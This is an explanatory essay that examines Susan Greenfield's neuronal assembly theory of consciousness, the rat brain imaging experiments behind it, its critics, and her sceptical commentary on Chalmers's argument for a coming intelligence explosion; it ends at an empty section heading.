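# Susan Greenfield's neuronal assembly theory of consciousness and her doubts about the singularity

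## The theory: consciousness grows with the size of a neuronal assembly

Susan Greenfield is a British neuroscientist at Oxford whose laboratory work was on diseases in which brain cells die. She also directed the Royal Institution, a London body that brings science to the public. Since the mid-1990s she has defended the theory that the more of a creature's brain cells are briefly active together, the more conscious it is at that moment. She calls such a group of cells a neuronal assembly. In 2012 she published a sceptical commentary on the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that machines may come to far exceed human intelligence, an event many writers call the singularity.

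Greenfield set out the theory in three books for general readers: *Journey to the Centers of the Mind* (1995), *The Private Life of the Brain* (2000) and *A Day in the Life of the Brain* (2016).

### Neurons, modulators and correlates

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical impulses, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. At a synapse, the narrow gap between two neurons, an impulse releases a chemical transmitter that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Some transmitters also act as modulators, which change how readily a neuron responds to other signals. Greenfield, in *O zi din viaţa creierului*, the Romanian edition of her 2016 book, compares a modulator to an office rumour of a pay rise. The rumour has no effect until a phone rings, and then the staff answer it more eagerly. Dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin, histamine and acetylcholine all work this way. They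 come from clusters of cells low in the brain whose fibres fan out widely above, and Greenfield calls them fountains.

Experience changes neurons and their connections permanently, or at least for a long time, which neuroscientists call plasticity. In her lecture *Windows on the Mind*, Greenfield (1998) describes a study of adult owl monkeys by Michael Merzenich's team. The monkeys learned to rotate a small disk with two fingers, and some months later the brain area serving those fingers had grown.

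A neural correlate of consciousness is the brain activity that goes with a conscious state, whether or not it explains that state. Greenfield claims to offer only a correlate. In an editorial, *Mind, brain and consciousness* (2002), she calls the question of how the activity of neurons turns into experience "another story completely". Anthony Campbell (1999), reviewing *Journey to the Centers of the Mind*, reports that she thought an answer was out of reach and probably always would be.

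### Why assemblies

Greenfield starts by denying that the brain has a centre of consciousness. Vision alone involves more than thirty regions, and a single region, such as the prefrontal cortex, takes part in several functions. Anaesthetics can suppress particular regions without abolishing consciousness. In *Dances with neurons* (1996), a book review for Times Higher Education, she wrote that she knew of no mechanism in neurons that operates only during consciousness and produces it on its own. She concludes that consciousness must arise from neurons that are not specialised for it.

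That last step doesn't necessarily follow, because a brain could lack a single centre and still depend on a fixed set of regions or cell types working together. The neuroscientist Christof Koch took roughly this position in a debate with her.

Her next premise is that consciousness comes in degrees, as if controlled by a dimmer switch. It grows as the brain grows, both in the womb and across species, and an adult's level goes up and down during the day. Her favourite case is the foetus. If a foetus is unconscious, something must later switch consciousness on. She thinks birth is a poor candidate, because the brain doesn't change suddenly at birth and a baby delivered by Caesarean never enters the birth canal. She also rejects the fortieth week, because parents visiting a premature baby would then be visiting an unconscious child until the due date. She finds further support in the stages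 of sleep and in the four stages of anaesthesia that the American doctor Arthur Guedel described in 1937.

The foetus is a problem for the view that consciousness begins at birth, but it does not rule out a fairly quick onset at some other point in development. The argument from sleep looks weaker, because two sleepers may differ in how hard they are to wake while neither experiences anything. Differences in the depth of unconsciousness therefore do not show that consciousness comes in degrees.

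Greenfield reasons that if consciousness varies continuously, its correlate must too. She therefore rejects any explanation based on whether brain regions are connected or disconnected, and looks for a process larger than a single cell but smaller than a region, which can grow and shrink from moment to moment. But she also reports that communication between regions becomes less efficient in deep sleep. Efficiency can vary continuously, so a theory that located consciousness in the exchange of signals between regions could also meet her requirement.

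Assemblies meet this requirement because they vary in extent and disappear within a second. They went unseen for so long because ordinary brain scans average activity over seconds and electrodes pick up only a few cells. In the 1990s, Amiram Grinvald and others in Israel made voltage-sensitive dye imaging practical. Researchers stain brain tissue with a dye whose glow changes with the voltage across cell membranes, then film the tissue.

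Greenfield, Badin and colleagues (2017), in *Optical imaging of the rat brain suggests a previously missing link*, define an assembly as a coalition of tens of millions of neurons that stays active for under a second. The definition does not depend on the borders between the brain's anatomical regions, and an assembly can cross them. The number of neurons varies across Greenfield's work. In her 2016 book, it is ten million or more. Badin, Fermani and Greenfield (2017), in *The Features and Functions of Neuronal Assemblies*, describe millions of neurons spread over one or two millimetres, and a little later thousands and tens of thousands.

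The 2017 review cites a count of about 120,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. At that density, a patch two millimetres across and two deep holds about 750,000 neurons, and one six or seven millimetres across, the width Greenfield's group observed in a living rat, would hold around eight million. So the official definition roughly fits the intact brain, but the assemblies in thin brain slices, where her group did much of its work, must be far smaller than the definition requires.

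Greenfield took two decades to reach this definition. In 1995 she called the groups gestalts, after the German school of psychology that held perception to be global, but the instruments of the day could not quite perform the tests she wanted. She was later surprised to find that the word "assembly" was missing from the index of her 2000 book. In 2001 a young researcher, Ed Mann, went to Japan to learn optical imaging so that her laboratory could set up its own system. Her 2016 book draws heavily on what the group then recorded.

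### The stone and the puddle

Greenfield argues that because people are always conscious of something, each moment of consciousness needs a trigger. She compares the process to a stone falling into a puddle. The stone is a hub, a fairly small group of neurons that past experience has wired together. When someone's grandmother comes into view, the hub built by earlier meetings with her becomes active, but the person is not yet aware of her. Activity then spreads from the hub and recruits a far larger population of neurons for a fraction of a second. These are the ripples, and how far they spread is the degree of consciousness at that moment.

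How far the ripples spread depends partly on the force of the throw, which represents the strength of the stimulus. A loud alarm clock spreads them further than a faint one. The size of the stone also matters, because some hubs link many more neurons than others. Modulators alter how easily the water moves. In the 1998 lecture, Greenfield also compares their effect to a boss telephoning managers who may be chatting, hung over or keen for a raise, so the same call never rouses quite the same network twice. A new stimulus, like another stone, can start a rival assembly that draws neurons away and stops the earlier one from growing.

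The psychologist Nick Haslam, reviewing *A Day in the Life of the Brain*, found the metaphor overworked and a little confusing, because a noise corresponds to the throw rather than the stone. But the metaphor does distinguish the hub, which takes seconds or longer to form and then lasts, from the ripples, which come and go in less than a second. Greenfield needs both timescales to explain how a lasting memory can influence a momentary experience.

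Her early evidence for the sequence came from Benjamin Libet, who gently pricked volunteers' skin while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The brain area for touch responded early, but the volunteers reported a tingle only after about half a second, when activity had spread well beyond that area. Greenfield interprets the early response as the stone and the later spread as the ripples.

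This reading doesn't fit easily with the dimmer switch comparison. If people feel nothing until activity has spread far enough, consciousness has a threshold and varies by degree only above it. A dimmer can have an off position, but then the old question about the foetus becomes when its brain first produces an assembly large enough for consciousness.

### How the activity spreads

Badin and colleagues ask how activity could spread so far and last so long. They stimulated the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in slices of rat brain. The signal crossed one or two millimetres to the cortex in about 5 milliseconds, then took another 20 to spread through it. Activity in such slices takes about 300 milliseconds to fall to a fifth of its peak.

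They doubt that synapses alone can produce this pattern. In their simulation of a network with only synaptic signals, the strongest activity sat at the advancing edge, whereas the dye showed it at the centre. They also estimate that synaptic firing would reach only a half to a fifth as far as the observed spread. So they add two other routes:

- Chemicals diffuse beyond the synapse, some of them released from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron normally receives signals. Diffusion reaches many cells at once, but it is too slow to do the job by itself.
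- Gap junctions are pores that join neighbouring cells, so that charged particles pass directly from one to the next. They are very fast.

Badin and colleagues propose that synapses, diffusion and gap junctions act together over about 250 to 300 milliseconds. They also suggest that self-sustaining electromagnetic waves help to excite nearby neurons, because the speed at which assemblies spread is consistent with such waves. This is weak evidence, since a match in speed does not show that the waves exist. The case against synapses alone is better, but it rests on a simple model given one very brief stimulus, and a model with richer connections might give different results. Slicing the brain also cuts the long fibres that deliver dopamine, serotonin and the other modulators, so a slice can show what triggers an assembly and how it spreads, but very little of how modulators affect that spread.

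The window of 250 to 300 milliseconds matters to Greenfield because it is close to the time a person needs to perceive a stimulus consciously, which she and her co-authors put at 270 milliseconds. They admit that each of their links between assemblies and consciousness is "relatively weak" on its own.

In the paper, that window is the time over which the signalling routes combine, not the time in which many assemblies merge into one experience. The idea of many assemblies comes from other work. In 1998 Greenfield called consciousness "spatially multiple, yet effectively single at any one time" and proposed that one assembly prevents another from forming. By 2017 Greenfield and colleagues suggested, citing the 2016 book, that "multiple and overlapping assemblies" correspond to the degree of consciousness from one moment to the next. This is a considerable change, because the theory no longer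 has a single assembly to measure at each moment and needs a rule for adding up the sizes of several, which the review does not give.

### Strong feeling against a developed self

*The Private Life of the Brain* also distinguishes mind from consciousness. People who are said to have lost or blown their minds are still conscious, so Greenfield concludes that the two words name different things. By mind she means the personal pattern of brain connections formed by experience, which differs even between identical twins. Consciousness is the first-person experience of the moment, which may draw on those connections heavily or hardly at all.

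*The Private Life of the Brain* approaches the general theory through the brain in childhood, addiction, nightmares and depression, according to The Skeptic's review (2008). Emotion connects these cases. In the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book (2002), emotion is the building block of consciousness, and adults feeling fear, anger or euphoria return to the mental state they had as infants. A small child has few connections with which to interpret things, so whatever is in front of it dominates its experience. A dancer at a rave has many, but the beat and the heat temporarily overwhelm them. The stronger the raw feeling, the less of the person's developed self is active at that moment.

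Metapsychology's reviewer of *The Private Life of the Brain* was not convinced that calling emotion the most basic form of consciousness helps explain what consciousness is. In Greenfield's theory, smaller assemblies mean less consciousness, so a person in terror, whose assemblies are small, is less conscious than the same person doing a crossword. Most people would say that the terror is the more vivid experience. Greenfield's scale seems to measure how much of a person's past bears on the present moment, which is closer to reflection than to feeling.

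Greenfield may have understood assembly size differently in her earlier theory. In Piero Scaruffi's (1999) summary of that theory, the size of a gestalt represents both the depth of consciousness and the intensity of feeling. It cannot represent both if the strongest emotions go with the smallest assemblies.

### Dreaming, pain and other states

Greenfield sorts a good many conditions by assembly size. The table gathers those in the 1998 lecture and the 2002 editorial.

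| State | Assembly | Her explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | Small | No strong stimulus from the senses |
| Early childhood | Small | Few connections between neurons |
| Downhill skiing, bungee jumping | Small | Rapid new stimuli cut each assembly short |
| Taking ecstasy | Small | Modulators no longer work efficiently |
| Schizophrenia | Small | A disturbance of dopamine |
| Clinical depression | Large | Impaired serotonin and noradrenaline, with few competing stimuli |

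Each explanation is plausible, but together they make the theory very flexible. A fault in the modulators shrinks assemblies in someone who has taken ecstasy but accompanies enlarged ones in someone who is depressed. Arousal makes neurons easier to recruit, which should enlarge an assembly, but it also brings competing stimuli, which should shrink it. Greenfield gives no rule for weighing these factors against each other, so it is hard to tell what assembly size the theory predicts for a new case.

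Dreaming is her fullest example. When the eyes are shut and the senses quiet, no strong stimulus drives the hub, so only flimsy assemblies form and dissolve. She suggests this is why a dreamer can be on a beach and then suddenly in a house. The levels of the modulators also fit this account. In the sleep phase richest in dreams, noradrenaline, dopamine, serotonin and histamine have almost vanished, though acetylcholine rises. The dreamer is passive, like the small child, and cannot reason the fear away.

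The passivity has other possible explanations. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch (2008) point out that parts of the prefrontal cortex are less active in this phase of sleep, which probably accounts for the loss of voluntary control. They also note that people who go blind after the age of about six or seven can still dream visually, and that neither sensory input nor movement is necessary for consciousness. So a weak stimulus from outside does not have to mean a faint experience. Greenfield also remarks that a dreamer's brain waves look the same as those of someone awake. Since she takes brain waves to reflect assemblies in coarse form, one would expect them to look different if the assemblies had shrunk.

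Greenfield says that pain increases with the size of the assembly, though she does not list it as a large-assembly state alongside depression. She starts from an experiment in which volunteers had cold or an electric current applied to their teeth until it hurt. Their pain threshold varied greatly with the time of day, although the nerve fibres were conducting the same signals. Since modulators follow a daily rhythm, she suggests that at some hours the same stimulus recruits more neurons and so hurts more. Other facts seem to fit the theory. Pain is absent from dreams ("at least in my dreams", she adds), depressed patients feel it more acutely, and people with schizophrenia have higher pain thresholds.

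Patients who take morphine often say that the pain is still there but no longer matters. In 2002, Greenfield proposed that the drug works by shrinking neuronal assemblies. Her own group later found that morphine made no significant difference to assemblies in slices of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. This result removes some of the support for her proposal, although a slice of rat brain differs from the brain of a person in pain.

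Pain is also hard to reconcile with the trade-off. *The Private Life of the Brain* associates being at the mercy of the senses with a small assembly, so someone in agony, who is about as much at their mercy as a person can be, should have a small one. But the reasoning about tooth pain implies that the assembly should be large.

### One scale or several

These difficulties all come from the premise that consciousness has a single scale. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen challenged that premise in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). They argued that states such as sleep, anaesthesia and the conditions that follow a coma differ along several dimensions, including what kinds of things a person can experience and what the person can then do with the experience. If one state is higher than another on the first dimension but lower on the second,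 there may be no answer to which is more conscious.

Dreams seem to be such a case, since they are rich in imagery but the dreamer has little control. So does terror, if vividness and reflection are separate dimensions. A rough ordering is still useful at the extremes, where a person under deep anaesthesia is clearly less conscious than the surgeon. It is harder to defend in the middle, where Greenfield, in Haslam's account, ranks classical music and jogging above rave music and fast sports.

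Even anaesthesia doesn't fit the comparison with a dimmer switch neatly. Greenfield and colleagues write that it is "not a unitary phenomenon" and covers several categories of brain state. Assemblies can also be measured in more than one way. In the rats they studied, deeper anaesthesia made assemblies narrower but longer-lasting, so ranking them by width would give the opposite order to ranking them by duration. Greenfield could match different features of assemblies to different dimensions of consciousness, but she would then have to give up the simple claim that consciousness grows with the size of an assembly.

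## What experiments and critics say about the theory

Since the early 2000s, Greenfield's laboratory has filmed assemblies in rat brains to find out what affects their size and how long they last. Most of the evidence for her theory comes from these films.

### Filming voltage

Greenfield's group uses voltage-sensitive dyes that lodge in the fatty membranes of cells. Wlodarczyk, McMillan and Greenfield (2006), in *High pressure effects in anaesthesia and narcosis*, describe the usual setup. A slice of brain sits in a chamber under a microscope, lit by a halogen lamp, and an electrode gives it a brief pulse. A camera then records the brightness of each point every few milliseconds, and the researchers divide any change by the original brightness.

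The dye's glow comes mainly from the mesh of fine branches between the cell bodies, so a bright patch means that voltages have shifted there, but not necessarily that the neurons are firing. Some dyes poison cells, fade under strong light or exaggerate the response to a stimulus, although newer ones are better. Laboratories also process their films differently, and Greenfield and colleagues complain that this makes it hard to compare results between groups. Researchers normally have to open the skull and remove the membrane beneath it to film a living brain, so they cannot use healthy volunteers who could describe what they felt.

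That last limit is the most serious for a theory of consciousness. In *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1998) points out that nobody has a consciousness meter, so researchers have to assume some outward sign of consciousness, usually a person's report or an animal's trained response, and look for brain activity that goes with it. He listed Greenfield's 1995 proposal among twenty candidates for that activity. Brain slices and anaesthetised rats can't report anything, so her group relied on a more indirect sign. Anaesthetics remove consciousness from whole animals, so their effect on assemblies may be part of how they remove it.

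### Anaesthetics and duration

Painkillers and anaesthetics both tend to reduce the firing of neurons, yet painkillers block pain and anaesthetics block consciousness. *Dynamics of neuronal assemblies are modulated by anaesthetics but not analgesics* (Collins, Mann and colleagues, 2007) compared their effects on slices of hippocampus from young rats. The researchers bathed the slices in a painkiller (morphine or gabapentin) or an anaesthetic (propofol or thiopental), gave each slice two electric pulses and filmed the response. With either anaesthetic, activity continued for up to 500 milliseconds after the second pulse, but neither painkiller had this effect. Electrodes in the same slices did not readily detect the difference.

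The drugs' known effects on synapses don't easily explain why only the anaesthetics prolonged the response. Morphine increased excitation without prolonging the response, and neither did gabapentin prolong it, although it depresses synapses much as the anaesthetics do. So Collins and colleagues seem to have found an effect that propofol and thiopental share, but two anaesthetics and two painkillers are a small basis for a general rule about anaesthetics.

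The result also concerns how long assemblies last, whereas the theory concerns their size. Greenfield and colleagues infer that consciousness may require hippocampal assemblies that form and disband within about 60 milliseconds. But in the same review they argue that brain activity contributes to consciousness only if it lasts about as long as conscious perception takes, roughly 270 milliseconds. They may mean that several short assemblies combine over the longer period. If so, the lifetime of a single assembly, which Collins and colleagues measured, is not what matters.

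A longer glow also doesn't necessarily mean more firing. Another laboratory injected current into neurons in the same part of the hippocampus and found that propofol cut the number of impulses they produced by about 94 per cent and thiopental by about 90 per cent, according to *Multiple synaptic and membrane sites of anesthetic action in the CA1 region*. The films may therefore show voltages that were slow to return to normal while very few cells fired.

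Greenfield's group later tested three more anaesthetics, pentobarbital, etomidate and ketamine, on brain slices from 14-day-old rats (Ghenciulescu, Pandit and colleagues, 2025, *The Differential Impact of Three Different Anesthetics on Large-Scale Neuronal Activity*). The slices covered part of the frontal cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers, and a section that kept the thalamus connected to the cortex. The group measured total brightness, sideways spread and duration at a range of concentrations, using six or seven slices per drug in each area. Every drug altered all three measures, but the effects on duration went in different directions.

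So prolonged activity is not a general sign of anaesthesia, at least in these areas. Ghenciulescu and colleagues wanted only to learn whether the drugs differed from one another, and they attached no physiological meaning to any particular pattern. They tested no painkillers, so it is unclear whether the changes in brightness and spread are specific to anaesthetics.

Ketamine is an awkward drug for testing Greenfield's theory. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026), a review of anaesthesia research, describes volunteers who became unresponsive on ketamine and later reported vivid experiences. If ketamine can stop a person responding without stopping experience, its effect on neuronal assemblies may have little to do with a loss of consciousness.

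### Size in living rats

Evidence about size has to come mainly from living brains. Devonshire, Grandy and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of urethane anaesthesia on sensory processing in the rat barrel cortex*, anaesthetised rats to different depths, moved a whisker and filmed the cortex. Each whisker has its own cluster of cells there, so the researchers knew where the response should begin. Averaged over seven rats, the response under light anaesthesia filled the camera's view within 12 milliseconds. The voltage then fell below its resting level and in places stayed there until 200 milliseconds after the whisker moved, which probably made the tissue ready for the next touch. Under deep anaesthesia the response was narrower and weaker and lasted longer, and this resetting largely failed.

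Greenfield's theory would predict the narrower response. But Devonshire and colleagues also found that deep anaesthesia weakened the response evenly across the patch. If every point dims by the same proportion, the faint edges can drop below what the camera detects, and the patch will look narrower even if activity reaches as far as before. They also compared two depths of anaesthesia and did not compare conscious rats with unconscious ones.

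Other laboratories have since compared awake animals with anaesthetised ones and found far more extensive responses in the awake animals. These findings could be the theory's most direct support, but Greenfield and her colleagues mention them as contradicting their own results and suspect that the dye exaggerated the responses. If they are right about the dye, the theory loses this support.

### Pressure

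In 1950 Frank Johnson and E. A. Flagler put tadpoles in alcohol about as strong as beer until they stopped moving. When the researchers raised the pressure to between 130 and 330 atmospheres, the tadpoles swam again. Other scientists later reported similar effects in newts and mice.

Wlodarczyk and colleagues built a chamber to film brain slices under pressure. At normal pressure, the strongest signal in a slice of hippocampus was confined to a single point near the electrode. At 32 atmospheres, a large region lit up. Greenfield and colleagues reason that because pressure both wakes anaesthetised animals and enlarges assemblies, larger assemblies may go with consciousness.

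The connection is weak. Wlodarczyk and colleagues called their result preliminary, pictured one slice and gave no sample size. They used no anaesthetic, so they did not film a reversal of anaesthesia. Their pressure of 32 atmospheres was also below the 50 to 150 at which the reversal usually happens. Johnson and Flagler found that pressure made even tadpoles given no alcohol more active, which suggests that it simply makes neurons more excitable. Greenfield and colleagues speculate that pressure works by adding thermal energy, but water hardly compresses, and 32 atmospheres would warm it by less than a tenth of a degree.

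Pressure reversal itself now looks much less reliable. *General anaesthetics as 'awakening agents'?* (2021) reviewed 31 papers and found the effect only in some species and at certain pressures and doses. It found equally good evidence for the opposite effect, in which a low dose of anaesthetic reversed the stupor that pressure had caused, and concluded that pressure cannot usefully reveal how anaesthetics work. Without a reliable link between pressure and anaesthesia, the 32-atmosphere film is evidence of little more than pressure's effect on assemblies.

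### Assemblies shrink as rats grow up

Greenfield holds that consciousness grows as the brain develops and that small children have small assemblies. But her group found that assemblies in rat brain slices became smaller between the ages of 7 and 60 days. Assemblies were smaller at 35 to 40 days than at 14 days in all three brain areas the group compared, and the decrease was larger in the cortex than in the basal forebrain, a region deeper in the brain.

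Older brain tissue is more opaque, because fatty insulation builds up around nerve fibres, so the shrinkage might have been an optical illusion. Greenfield and colleagues thought this unlikely, since most of the glow comes from parts of the neuron that never acquire insulation. That seems a reasonable defence of the measurement, but the theory does not predict the result.

Greenfield could reply that an adult's assemblies are large because experience has linked distant neurons, and that slicing the brain cuts these links. This is plausible, but if slices cannot show how large an adult's assemblies are, they are a poor test of the theory, and slice results that seem to support it are weaker evidence too.

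### Sight and hearing

Greenfield's group also asked whether assemblies could help explain why seeing feels different from hearing, even though the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have much the same layered structure and receive the same kind of electrical impulse. In *Differential dynamics of transient neuronal assemblies in visual compared to auditory cortex*, Chakraborty, Sandberg and Greenfield (2007) stimulated slices of both areas in what they took to be the middle layer. They found no significant difference in the assemblies' size or brightness. For about the first 200 milliseconds, the activity spread broadly in both areas. Between 250 and 300 milliseconds, it concentrated near the electrode in the visual slices and closer to the brain's surface in the auditory ones.

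The timing is interesting because conscious perception takes about as long. But the slices received electric pulses, not sights or sounds, so the experiment compares two pieces of tissue rather than two experiences. Greenfield and colleagues suggest that wiring may explain the difference. Fibres from the thalamus end mostly in the middle layer of the visual cortex, whereas many reach the upper layers of the auditory cortex.

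They also wonder whether the difference is related to anaesthesia, since hearing is the last sense lost and the first to return. That would be worth testing. But the result offers little support for the central claim, because the assemblies differed in where the activity was, not in how large they were.

### Assemblies without consciousness

The slice experiments all raise a difficulty for the theory, because a slice of rat brain forms assemblies but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. The anthropologist Charles Whitehead made this point after Greenfield showed her films at a conference in Hong Kong in 2009. In *Six Keynote Papers on Consciousness with some Comments on their Social Implications* (2010), he wrote that the moving clouds of colour had the fluctuating quality one would expect of a stream of consciousness. But he doubted that assemblies were sufficient for consciousness, because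 they presumably accompany unconscious brain processes as well. He added that even a perfect correlation between assemblies and consciousness would not show whether one caused the other or something else caused both.

Greenfield's natural reply is that the assemblies in slices are far smaller than her definition requires. That would explain why a slice isn't conscious, but it would also mean that the slice experiments studied something smaller than the assemblies her theory is about.

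Experiments on living rats also pose a problem for the theory. Under light anaesthesia, a touch on one whisker set off activity that filled the camera's view, although Greenfield and colleagues accept that anaesthesia abolishes the perception of such a touch. Greenfield could reply that even these assemblies were too small, but to make that convincing she would have to say how large an assembly must be. Her definition gives only a rough number of neurons, with no evidence that consciousness begins there.

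Greenfield has conceded much of this. She and her colleagues describe the link between hippocampal assemblies and consciousness as "necessary but not sufficient". They call each piece of their evidence circumstantial but find the pieces persuasive together. They also acknowledge that the evidence comes only from rats and a few brain regions, and mostly from their own laboratory.

The first concession weakens the theory most. In Scientific American's *What Is Consciousness?*, Koch defines the neural correlates of consciousness as the minimal mechanisms that are "jointly sufficient" for a particular experience. By that standard, something that is merely necessary for consciousness, such as a heartbeat, is at most part of a correlate.

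Assemblies also change for reasons that have no obvious connection with consciousness. Greenfield's group studies an enzyme fragment that may contribute to Alzheimer's disease. The fragment made assemblies last longer in slices of frontal cortex without significantly changing their spread, while a longer version shrank assemblies in the basal forebrain. This sensitivity makes the films useful for testing drugs. It also means that a change in assemblies under anaesthesia is not, by itself, evidence of a link with losing consciousness.

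### The debate with Koch

Greenfield and Koch debated the question at Oxford in the summer of 2006 and published a written version in Scientific American in October 2007. *A Consciousness Debate* (Bownds, 2007) reproduces the magazine's summaries of their two models. For Koch, each experience depends on a particular coalition of pyramidal neurons, the large cells that carry much of the cortex's output. The coalition links the back of the cortex to the front, and each stimulus activates a different one. For Greenfield, the extent of the coordinated activity matters, and no type of neuron has a special role.

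Anaesthesia ought to help decide between Koch's theory and Greenfield's. If Koch is right, anaesthetics should work by disabling particular cells or circuits, and several research groups have found that different anaesthetics suppress the thalamus and midbrain. Greenfield and colleagues report the objection that some anaesthetics make neurons fire more, and that firing also increases in epileptic seizures, when people can lose consciousness. This is a fair objection to the idea that unconsciousness is just a lack of activity.

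But seizures are at least as much of a problem for Greenfield. Badin and colleagues mention drugs that turn assemblies into "broad and erratic epileptiform activity". If very many neurons can fire together during a seizure while the person is unconscious, size and coordination cannot be enough for consciousness. She could say that the activity must also have the right pattern, which would bring her closer to Koch.

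More recent experiments give Koch some support. *Awake perception is associated with dedicated neuronal assemblies in cerebral cortex* (2022) compared the groups of neurons that responded to sounds with those active spontaneously. In awake animals, each sound activated its own group, distinct from the spontaneous ones. Under three different anaesthetics, the two became indistinguishable in the cortex but not in the thalamus. This suggests that it matters which neurons are active, not only how many.

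Kordas also describes a study of mice in which anaesthesia made pyramidal neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex fire in synchrony over a wide area. The researchers did not consistently find this effect in other cells. Koch's side of the magazine debate pictured these pyramidal neurons. The finding is awkward for Greenfield's theory because the neurons became more synchronised as the mice lost consciousness.

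Kordas reports that propofol limits the size of neuronal avalanches, bursts of activity that spread from neuron to neuron. If avalanches are anything like assemblies, this supports Greenfield, because it is the change in size her theory requires. However, propofol also makes avalanches briefer, whereas it made the assemblies that Collins and colleagues filmed last longer.

Bownds thought a blend of the two models was probably closest to the truth. In such a blend, the particular neurons in a coalition might determine what a person experiences, and the coalition's size might influence how strongly the person experiences it. Size would still matter, as Greenfield argues, but she would have to give up her claim that the neurons need no special identity.

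### Standing among other theories

Haslam wrote in 2017 that Greenfield's account had "yet to gain much traction among neuroscientists". He said this was because the experimental evidence that assemblies are critical was rather scant, and because neuroscientists tended to believe that consciousness depends more on activity echoing between brain regions than on single assemblies. Kordas's review fits the second reason. He writes that anaesthetics disrupt consciousness mainly by interfering with how pyramidal neurons combine their inputs and how the cortex and thalamus communicate, while local activity often continues.

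Rival theories have not done especially well either. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has paid for a series of contests in which supporters of competing theories agree on experiments to test them. The first matched global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, against integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts form a unified whole. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that neither won outright. The results appeared in Nature in April 2025 and challenged both theories, according to the press release *Landmark experiment sheds new light on the origins of consciousness* (2025).

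Zimmer (2023) recounts that Koch bet Chalmers that scientists would find a neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years, and lost. Greenfield's theory is therefore not unusual in being unconfirmed. But the two theories in the contest had made predictions definite enough for an experiment to contradict, and hers was not included.

A fairer test of her theory looks possible. Scientists have used voltage-sensitive dyes in behaving monkeys since at least 2002, and Chalmers describes experiments in which monkeys press a bar to indicate what they see. Researchers could show a monkey the same very faint image many times and compare the assemblies when it reported seeing the image with those when it did not. If the assemblies were reliably larger when the monkey saw the image, and grew before it prepared to press the bar, Greenfield would have evidence about consciousness itself, which experiments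 on brain slices cannot provide.

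## Why Greenfield doubted that machines will out-think people

Greenfield's theory is about how conscious a creature is, but Chalmers's argument is about how intelligent machines can become, so she had to connect consciousness to intelligence before she could use her neuroscience against him. By all accounts of her commentary, the connection she used was understanding.

### The symposium

Chalmers presented his argument at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and published it the following year in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls discussing the talk with him during a consciousness conference in Tucson, where they thought it would suit a special issue of commentaries. The commentaries filled two issues.

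The 26 commentaries included one by Greenfield, the only neuroscientist among the contributors. In his reply, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four commentaries that described a singularity as likely, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical, and about seven, including Greenfield's, that were thoroughly sceptical.

Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offered "reality checks" on Chalmers's philosophy. She organised them around the three questions in his conclusion:

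- Will there be a singularity? Chalmers thought it was "not out of the question", and that a lack of motivation was more likely to prevent it than a lack of ability.
- How should people negotiate it? Very carefully, he answered, by building appropriate values into machines and by confining the first ones to virtual worlds.
- How can people fit into the world that follows? He recommended uploading, which means moving a person's mind to a computer by emulating that person's brain.

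### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
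3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, since his argument would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. If the brain were impossible to copy, for instance, that would instead count against his case for the first premise.

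The second premise relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve. If engineers reach AI through machine learning, they can probably improve the learning procedure and get AI+. For the third premise, he borrows the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 reasoning that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better than people at designing machines.

That reasoning works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers admits that it might not. If a 10 per cent gain led to only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain would level off at about 21 per cent, far short of AI++. He considers this assumption of proportionality the most crucial in the argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

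Greenfield's reported objections all concern the first premise. Chalmers's main support for it is the emulation argument, where an emulation is a simulation close enough to reproduce roughly how the brain makes a person behave:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of every other organ seem to. He supports the second step by claiming that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as one likes, and by pointing to steady progress in simulating biology. The third step is true more or less by definition, because he measures intelligence only by behaviour.

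His second argument for AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He later treated this argument as secondary, because evolution may have needed a great deal of luck or a history too complex to repeat.

### Did she engage the argument?

Awret reports that Greenfield rejected the first two steps of the emulation argument and held that the brain is non-computational, but Chalmers wrote that she and three other sceptics expressed their doubts "without really engaging these arguments". Both descriptions could be fair, because Awret used an outline of Chalmers's article to introduce the commentaries and may have matched her objections to particular steps himself.

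According to Chalmers, Greenfield also complained that he had not defined "singularity". He replied that he had done so in his first sentence. He is right in substance, although that sentence is a question and the definition comes in the next two. Two pages later, he also distinguishes three senses of the word and chooses one.

Greenfield would have had a better case over "intelligence". Chalmers first assumes that one scale can rank the intelligence of any system, much as she assumes that one scale can rank consciousness. He then restates the argument without that assumption, and the restatement matters for her point about wisdom.

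### A brain that is not a computer

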